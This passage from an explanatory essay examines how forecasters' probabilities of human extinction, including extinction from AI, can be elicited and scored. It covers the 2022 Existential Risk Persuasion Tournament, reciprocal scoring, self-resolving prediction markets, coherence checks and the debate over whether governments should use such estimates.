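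The stakes were small too. The biggest prize in the experiments with invented names was $25, and the students in the box experiment typically won or lost about 20p per choice. An expert whose research grant depends on sounding worried has far more to gain from a false answer. Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt that even substantial payments would persuade people to admit to stigmatised behaviour, partly because it is hard to pay people according to their answers while keeping them anonymous.

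None of these experiments shows how people answer when they expect never to learn the truth about a future event. Researchers could come closer by asking experts about events a year away, paying them immediately based on how their answers compare with other experts', and checking the forecasts later. But experts who know that someone will check their forecasts may be careful simply to avoid embarrassment, which is much less of a concern with a question about 2100.

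## Could extinction probabilities be elicited by comparing forecasters?

An organiser who compares forecasters with each other can pay them long before 2100. This avoids the distortions from delay and extinction and weakens those from personal stakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that quick feedback helps people learn. For example, a team can find out almost immediately how well it predicted another team's 25-year forecasts of engineered pandemics.

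The main attempt to use such payments on human extinction is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who summarised its results on artificial intelligence together with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. (The summary's medians for artificial intelligence come from 88 superforecasters, so the two counts don't quite match.)

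*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the project's stages. Participants first made forecasts on 59 questions alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and later showed each merged group the forecasts and arguments of others. Participants could revise their numbers after each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the project.

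For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. They asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and rewarded those who predicted the others most accurately. They also offered money for persuasive written arguments.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
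| Artificial intelligence causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Artificial intelligence causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the first three rows are specialists in artificial intelligence. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The figures for extinction from any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

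The reciprocal score depended on how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, not on their own estimates of extinction by 2100. The score therefore gave them no reason to shift those estimates towards the crowd, but it also gave them no direct reward for stating them honestly. This makes the 0.38% and the 3% closer to careful answers given without such a reward than to answers elicited by a scoring rule.

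### Do extinction questions meet the theory's conditions?

The mechanisms with the strongest guarantees need many similar questions. Kong's determinant mechanism would need 20 if forecasters chose from ten ranges of probability. Extinction is a single event. An organiser can divide it into questions by cause and by date, but nuclear war and artificial intelligence are very different dangers, and the dates overlap, because extinction by 2050 also counts as extinction by 2100.

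Dividing the question creates another difficulty because people in the tournament who gave high estimates for artificial intelligence also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Two sincere pessimists who answer "high" to everything agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay them nothing, the same as it would pay two people who answered "high" without thinking.

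Small probabilities also make the payments insensitive to errors. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 under the quadratic rule for predicting the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Someone who predicts 3% loses 69 cents, and someone who predicts 0.088% loses less than one cent. A logarithmic rule at $1,000 per point penalises the same errors more, by about $19 and $2.60.

How an organiser phrases a question about tiny probabilities can also shift everyone's answers at once. A reader of the institute's announcement cited a public survey in which people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. Another reader suspected that the very unlikely events offered as examples had more effect than the format. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants were less susceptible, because the experts already had considered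 views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But if a format did lower or raise all their answers by the same factor, the answers would still match each other, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

The ranges that the Bayesian truth serum relies on can also produce strange payments. Lehmann describes a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues, who used the serum to collect experts' long-range forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by at least 51%, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise in between would have earned negative ones.

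Most of the theory also assumes a common prior. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen note in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) that if people share a prior and their evidence is independent given the outcome, they can pool everything they know and reach the same probability in one round of honestly announcing their beliefs in turn. The tournament's participants had four months, and their group medians for extinction from artificial intelligence still differed by a factor of eight.

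Different expectations about technology explain only part of that gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

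This matters for payment because people with different starting beliefs can also misjudge each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about artificial intelligence overestimated how worried the others were. Suppose an organiser uses the truth serum, and participants predict on average that 20% of people will choose "above 10%", but only 10% do. Everyone who honestly chose that range then gets an information score of −0.69. A pessimist who expected this would have a reason to choose a lower range.

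Many experts' positions are also already public. Hadshar lists earlier estimates of extinction or a comparable catastrophe from artificial intelligence, over various periods, that range from 0.0005% to 10%. A participant who has read them can predict what those experts will say without thinking about the danger. The tournament has made this easier, because anyone who joins a similar panel now can look up its figures of 0.38% and 3%.

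Finally, a forecaster may know something that they expect others not to know. A biologist who has seen an unpublished result might put the chance of a deadly pandemic at 10% but expect the other team's median to be 1%. If the organiser pays $1,000 under the quadratic rule for closeness to that median, the biologist expects to lose about $8 by honestly answering 10%. If the biologist answers 1% instead, the organiser misses information that nobody else could supply. Asking separately for the biologist's own view, as the tournament did, avoids the $8 loss but relies on the biologist's goodwill.

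### Better judgment or better knowledge of the consensus?

Participants who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of every extinction risk in the tournament. For artificial intelligence by 2100, the medians were:

| | Whole group | Best fifth at predicting others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Specialists in artificial intelligence | 3% | 0.24% |

The last figure comes from only five people, so it is really the answer of whoever was in the middle.

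One explanation is that people who understand others' beliefs are better judges in general. Studies of short-range forecasts give this some support. Lehmann reviews work by Wang and colleagues (2021), who ranked forecasters in old datasets by comparing their answers with each other. Discarding the bottom 90% of forecasters slightly improved the combined forecast in many of the datasets. Atanasov and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's estimate and added those scores to people's track records. In one tournament this identified skilled forecasters much earlier than track records alone, but in another the crowd-based scores were barely informative.

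The other explanation is that low estimates were common, and a consensus is easier to predict if you share it. People often use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's, as the worried participants seem to have done. Suppose the median estimate is 0.38%, and one forecaster believes the risk is 3.8% while another believes it is 0.038%. If each guesses the geometric mean of the true median and their own belief, they will say 1.2% and 0.12%. Both are wrong by a factor of about three, but the pessimist's squared error is ten times as large. A quadratic rule would therefore make the optimist look like the better judge of other people's opinions, whatever the true risk.

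The superforecasters' results fit this second explanation. They scored higher than the experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

The later results also count against treating the superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores as a sign of better judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the near-term questions that have resolved. Both groups had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters did so by more, and that language models had scored well above expectations on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Underestimating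 progress doesn't prove that someone has underestimated the risk of extinction, but it weakens the case for giving more weight to the superforecasters' lower extinction estimates because of their reciprocal scores.

Within each group, the better predictors also gave lower estimates, but either explanation could account for this. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that two forecasting groups with strong records elsewhere, Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence than the average superforecaster, but admitted that such a small sample proves little.

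The "consensus" also depends on whom the organiser invites. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which extinction risk is a major concern. A panel with more people from that movement would probably have had higher median estimates of extinction risk. The most accurate prediction of those medians would then also have been higher, even though the risk itself was the same.

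### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a mechanism that handles exact probabilities and needs only one question. They call it a self-resolving prediction market, and it works like this:

1. The organiser publishes a starting probability.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a new probability.
3. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed chance, so nobody knows who will be last.
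4. The final report takes the place of the truth. Forecasters earn money if they moved the probability closer to it, and lose money if they moved it further away.
5. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too few people came after them.

If a forecaster changes the probability from *h* to *g*, and the final report is *r*, the payment is:

r × ln(g / h) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − g) / (1 − h)]

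Suppose a forecaster raises a market's probability of extinction from 2% to 5%, and the market pays $1,000 per point of score. The forecaster earns about $16 if the market closes at 5% and about $7 if it closes at 4%, but loses about $12 if it closes at 2%.

The final forecaster has seen everyone's reports, so an honest forecaster has no reason to expect the final probability to be higher or lower than their own. But a forecaster can try to influence the final report. In an example from the paper, the starting probability is 50%, and the first person's evidence implies either 49% or 99%. The second person has very little evidence of their own and believes the first person's report. If the organiser pays only for closeness to the second report, the first person scores −0.69 by honestly reporting 49%. Falsely reporting 99% scores about −0.06, because both people then give almost the same confident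 answer.

The flat fee for the last few forecasters addresses this problem by ensuring that several people with their own evidence always report after a forecaster and before the report that determines that forecaster's payment. Their evidence gradually reduces the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues derive how many later reports are enough to make honesty strictly the best choice when the others are honest. They also offer an approximate version for an organiser who doesn't know how easily one piece of evidence could pass for another. The organiser chooses a small amount, such as one cent, and calculates how many later reports are needed so that nobody can expect to gain more than that by lying.

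For the earlier example of reviewers examining a scientific claim, the formula gives 12 later reports. If the organiser wants to score 100 reviewers on average, the market should have a 1 in 112 chance of closing after each report. It then has about a 10% chance of closing within the first 12 reports, in which case everyone receives the flat fee.

The number of later reports needed can be far larger when one forecaster knows much more than the rest. Suppose an expert's evidence points the right way 90% of the time and everyone else's 55% of the time. The same formula then gives 547 later reports, more than three times the number of people in the 2022 tournament. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a safe number, not the minimum. But an organiser should expect large differences in knowledge when specialists and generalists forecast extinction together.

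The proofs also require forecasters to share a prior and to have evidence that is independent given the outcome. Forecasters who have all read the same few books about extinction don't meet the second condition, so the hundredth report may add almost nothing to the first ten. The main results don't account for the cost of research or for forecasters' risk aversion.

In the approximate version, the number of later reports can also rise steeply when the current probability is very close to 0% or 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unimportant because people who are already so sure have little practical need for forecasts. That is reasonable for most subjects, but less so for extinction, where a government might respond very differently to a probability of 1% than to one of 0.01%.

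The market deals well with the familiar problem of forecasters all agreeing to repeat the starting probability. If they do, nobody improves on the previous report, so they earn only the flat fees, whereas honest forecasters can expect to earn more. This protection depends on comparing everyone with a single final report. If the organiser instead compared each person with someone a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%, and each would appear to have improved enormously on the previous report.

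An extinction market also has to close soon. If it stayed open until 2060, it could pay only survivors, and forecasters would again have a reason to understate the probability of extinction.

### Could such a market float free of the facts?

Ordinary prediction markets eventually pay according to what happened, so traders who know better can profit by correcting a wrong price. A self-resolving market never pays according to what happened. Lehmann compares a simple version, in which a contract is worth whatever its closing price is, to a bubble with no underlying value.

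The same worry applies to the more careful design if forecasters doubt that the others are honest. Suppose the market stands at 1%, and a forecaster who thinks the probability is 10% expects everyone else to stay near 1%. Raising the market to 10% would cost that forecaster about $71 if it closed at 1%, so leaving it at 1% is safer. Campaigners could also exploit the design. If they made up a tenth of the forecasters, they would have a one-in-ten chance of making the final report.

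Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, defends the idea by arguing that participants have to coordinate on something, and that the truth may be the natural choice because people generally prefer to be honest and no other strategy is obviously better. A 2018 paper with the same main title also bases its argument on what is likely to stand out to everyone in the market.

Ahlstrom-Vij tested this with online participants who used play money to predict the share of black balls in an urn. They saw random draws from the urn as they traded. The self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but very few participants passed a test on the rules, and many may therefore have thought they were trading in an ordinary market. Slamka and colleagues (2012) ran a similar comparison with 78 people and found the self-resolving versions slightly less accurate. On yes-or-no questions,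 those versions did no better than chance.

Lehmann also describes a real market that ended this way by accident. Psychologists had traded on whether published findings would replicate, and when the replications took too long, the researchers paid them according to the final prices. None of the psychologists objected, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the psychologists had traded expecting the replication results to settle their bets.

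The traders kept seeing new draws from the urn, which made the true share an easy point to coordinate on. Forecasters of extinction have no such draws, so they could coordinate on a well-known published estimate or a round number such as 1% as easily as on their honest beliefs. Nobody had tested Srinivasan and colleagues' version when they published it, and they called such tests the most important next step.

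### From other people's beliefs to the event

If forecasters saw the same evidence and gave the same answers in a world with a 0.4% risk of extinction and a world with a 30% risk, reciprocal scoring, the truth serum and a self-resolving market would pay the same amounts in both. These scores measure what people believe about other informed people, so they are informative about extinction only if those other people would have answered differently had the risk been different.

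An organiser can check that link on questions that resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend treating such scores as imperfect proxies, and trusting them only where they make forecasts less erratic, less biased or better at predicting real outcomes. The institute plans to compare the tournament's forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 with what happens. If the people who predicted others best are also the most accurate about pandemics, wars and technology in 2050, their low estimates of extinction will deserve more weight. Applying that result to extinction would still require assuming that skill at forecasting events with many precedents extends to an event with none.

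## What is an unscored probability worth?

An organiser can also ask for a probability without scoring it. Every forecaster gets the same fee, or no fee, whatever probability they state, so reporting zero on extinction earns no more than reporting 20%. The forecaster's survival, impatience and savings therefore no longer affect which answer pays best. But careful forecasts earn no more than careless ones, so how much research forecasters do depends on their interest in the subject.

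Lehmann calls this method introspection and thinks peer prediction and similar mechanisms should have to beat it, because most researchers outside economics already use it. Lehmann thinks it mostly works fine, and in the Halloween game, players paid a flat fee were far more honest than those paid by peer prediction.

However, a flat fee does nothing to counter outside pressure. The forecaster described earlier would pay $1 to avoid misreporting by ten percentage points. If an audience offers goodwill worth 10 cents for each point added to the forecast, that forecaster does best under a flat fee by reporting five points too high. Adding the $1,000 quadratic reward reduces the overstatement to less than half a point.

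### Do people tell the truth when lying pays?

Many people are honest even when lying would earn them more. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies with a similar design. In a typical one, each person rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for reporting a higher one. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare a large group's reports with how often each number should come up.

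If the highest number pays $1 and the lowest pays nothing, honest people earn 50 cents on average, and people who always claim the highest number earn $1. People actually earned the equivalent of about 62 cents on average, so they gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The data cover more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, including bankers and nuns. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference.

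Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with over 1,600 people to find out why. When they raised the true chance of a winning draw from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim looked less suspicious. People also exaggerated less when the researchers could see the draw. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

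This is encouraging for flat-fee forecasts, since people who rolled a die had a clear reason to lie and many forecasters don't. But unlike someone who knows they rolled a four, a forecaster who hesitates between 5% and 10% may have no definite belief to misreport, and can choose the more convenient number without feeling dishonest.

The wish to be seen as honest also gives less protection, because published expert estimates of extinction risk vary so widely that almost any answer looks sincere. An expert may also care far more about a research grant or a hoped-for law than about $50. People in the die studies often claimed the second-highest number instead of the highest, and shading a forecast by a few points is a similarly modest lie. The studies suggest that experts paid a flat fee are unlikely to lie outright about distant risks, but they are weak evidence against shading. They also don't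 test whether experts would forecast carefully, because reading a die takes no research.

### Comparing a forecaster's answers with each other

An organiser can compare a forecast for 2100 with the same person's other forecasts before the outcome is known. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish coherence (obeying the rules of logic and probability) from correspondence (agreeing with the facts).

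A wider event can't be less likely than a narrower one it contains, and the probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2050. In 2020, the Metaculus forecasts broke the first of these rules. They gave a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 95% of people by 2100, but a 2% chance of human extinction by then.

This doesn't prove that any individual was careless, because different people may have answered the two questions. If the same people had answered both coherently, the median for extinction could not have been the higher one.

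An organiser can improve such a pair of forecasts without knowing the outcome. Changing both to 1.5% lowers their combined quadratic penalty whatever happens:

| What happens by 2100 | Penalty for 1% and 2% | Penalty for 1.5% and 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No catastrophe on this scale | 0.00050 | 0.00045 |
| More than 95% die, but some survive | 0.98050 | 0.97045 |
| Everyone dies | 1.94050 | 1.94045 |

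Coherentization means adjusting forecasts to obey the rules of probability, and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes it as a way to make them more accurate. Organisers can also give more weight to people whose forecasts follow those rules more closely. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which this weighting improved a group's combined forecast.

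Conditional forecasts allow a further check. The superforecasters' follow-up medians for extinction from artificial intelligence by 2100 were 0.225% overall and 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. A person who gives both answers can't coherently put the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070 above 22.5%, since a 23% chance would make the overall risk at least 0.23%.

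Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Suppose one person gives extinction a 0.001% chance by 2050 and a 0.01% chance by 2100, while another gives it 1% and 10%. Both sets of forecasts are coherent, although they differ by a factor of 1,000. Someone who invents numbers can also pass a coherence check by making sure they rise with the date. These checks can therefore catch careless mistakes, but not errors or made-up numbers that are consistent with each other.

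### Asking the same question in another way

Mellers and colleagues suggest two "silver standards" for when the usual tests aren't available. People should give similar answers to similar questions, and different answers to questions that differ. A forecaster who answers 1% to every question meets the first standard but not the second.

Forecasts of very small probabilities can fail the first test badly, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey. When college graduates answered in percentages, their median chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they saw examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then filled in the missing number in "1 in X", and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction from artificial intelligence, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

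In each pair of medians, extinction from any cause is likelier than extinction from artificial intelligence, as coherence requires, so only the second survey revealed the problem. That survey both changed the format and added the examples. To separate the two effects, researchers could show some people the same rare events as percentages, and give others the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

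The choice of possible answers can also affect the probability people give. When people estimated their chance of ranking first in a random group of four, they gave an average of 38% if the only alternative was "not first", but about 25% if they had to divide 100% among all four ranks. A yes-or-no question about extinction might similarly get higher answers than one that lists extinction among ten possible futures.

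Errors like these can change what a government should do. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a major hurricane, where a 0.1% chance may not justify any preparation, a 1% chance could justify a lot, and a 10% chance could justify compulsory evacuation. An organiser who gets 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another doesn't know which of these responses is justified. Matching answers would be reassuring, but a forecaster could also give them by repeating a memorised published estimate without having thought about the risk.

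### Should governments use these estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that unscored probabilities shouldn't inform policy, at least for extinction from artificial intelligence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a huge one. A forecaster who can't explain an estimate can point to a good record on similar questions.

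They think all three fail for artificial intelligence. Nothing similar has happened before, and no reliable theory predicts how the technology and its regulation will develop. A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, since nobody would believe an accomplished election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the quadratic score.

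Those figures assume that the two forecast different events, so differences in luck far outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events implies a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If each is really a one-in-a-million event, almost certainly none will. Organisers could therefore test forecasters on other rare events, but they would still have to assume that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction.

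These objections concern missing evidence, which is a separate problem from incentives, and they would apply even if every forecaster were honest. Asteroid experts have good evidence, but if forecasts are scored only when humanity survives, they would still do best to report a zero chance of extinction. A forecaster paid a flat fee may sincerely report a 3% risk from artificial intelligence with almost no evidence for it. Better incentives could encourage that forecaster to look for evidence, but wouldn't help if there is none to find.

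The number alone doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% should report about 1%, and so should someone with strong evidence that it is 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two identical estimates can have different implications for policy. An organiser can distinguish these two forecasters by asking for the range of plausible values and the reasons behind them.

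Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and they don't think a forecaster's hunch is good enough. They also doubt that officials interpret the numbers as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of the chance of doom as optimistic.

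### Can policymakers do without a probability?

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If costs and benefits are all that matter, the rule is worth having when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive acts as if the chance is lower than that.

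*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, makes a related point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting the development of artificial intelligence would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Without numbers, readers can't tell how large an increase or what range they have in mind, and people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently.

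The post also argues that forecasts are useful because people can revise them as news arrives. In its example, someone puts the existential risk from artificial intelligence at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. These numbers are incoherent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000. The example supports writing numbers down, since words would have hidden the mistake, but it also shows how easily even professionals make mistakes with tiny probabilities.

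One of the essay's readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. A forecaster who gives 3% might already be assuming that governments will act. Forecasters could instead give one probability with the policy and one without it, though this would double the number of unverifiable answers.

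Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolve quickly, and not to assess extreme risks. Long-range judgment can still have value. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

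Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that governments should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the experts' if they use any from the tournament. The two groups were similarly accurate on near-term questions, which weakens that advice. Both did substantially better than educated members of the public, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so track records don't yet show which estimate to trust.

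A disputed estimate can be enough for some decisions. If a cheap precaution against artificial intelligence is worth taking at any extinction risk above 0.01%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% both support it, and a government doesn't need to know which is more accurate. If a costly restriction is worth imposing only above 1%, the two figures support opposite decisions. The government would then need better evidence, or a reason for its decision that doesn't depend on the exact probability.
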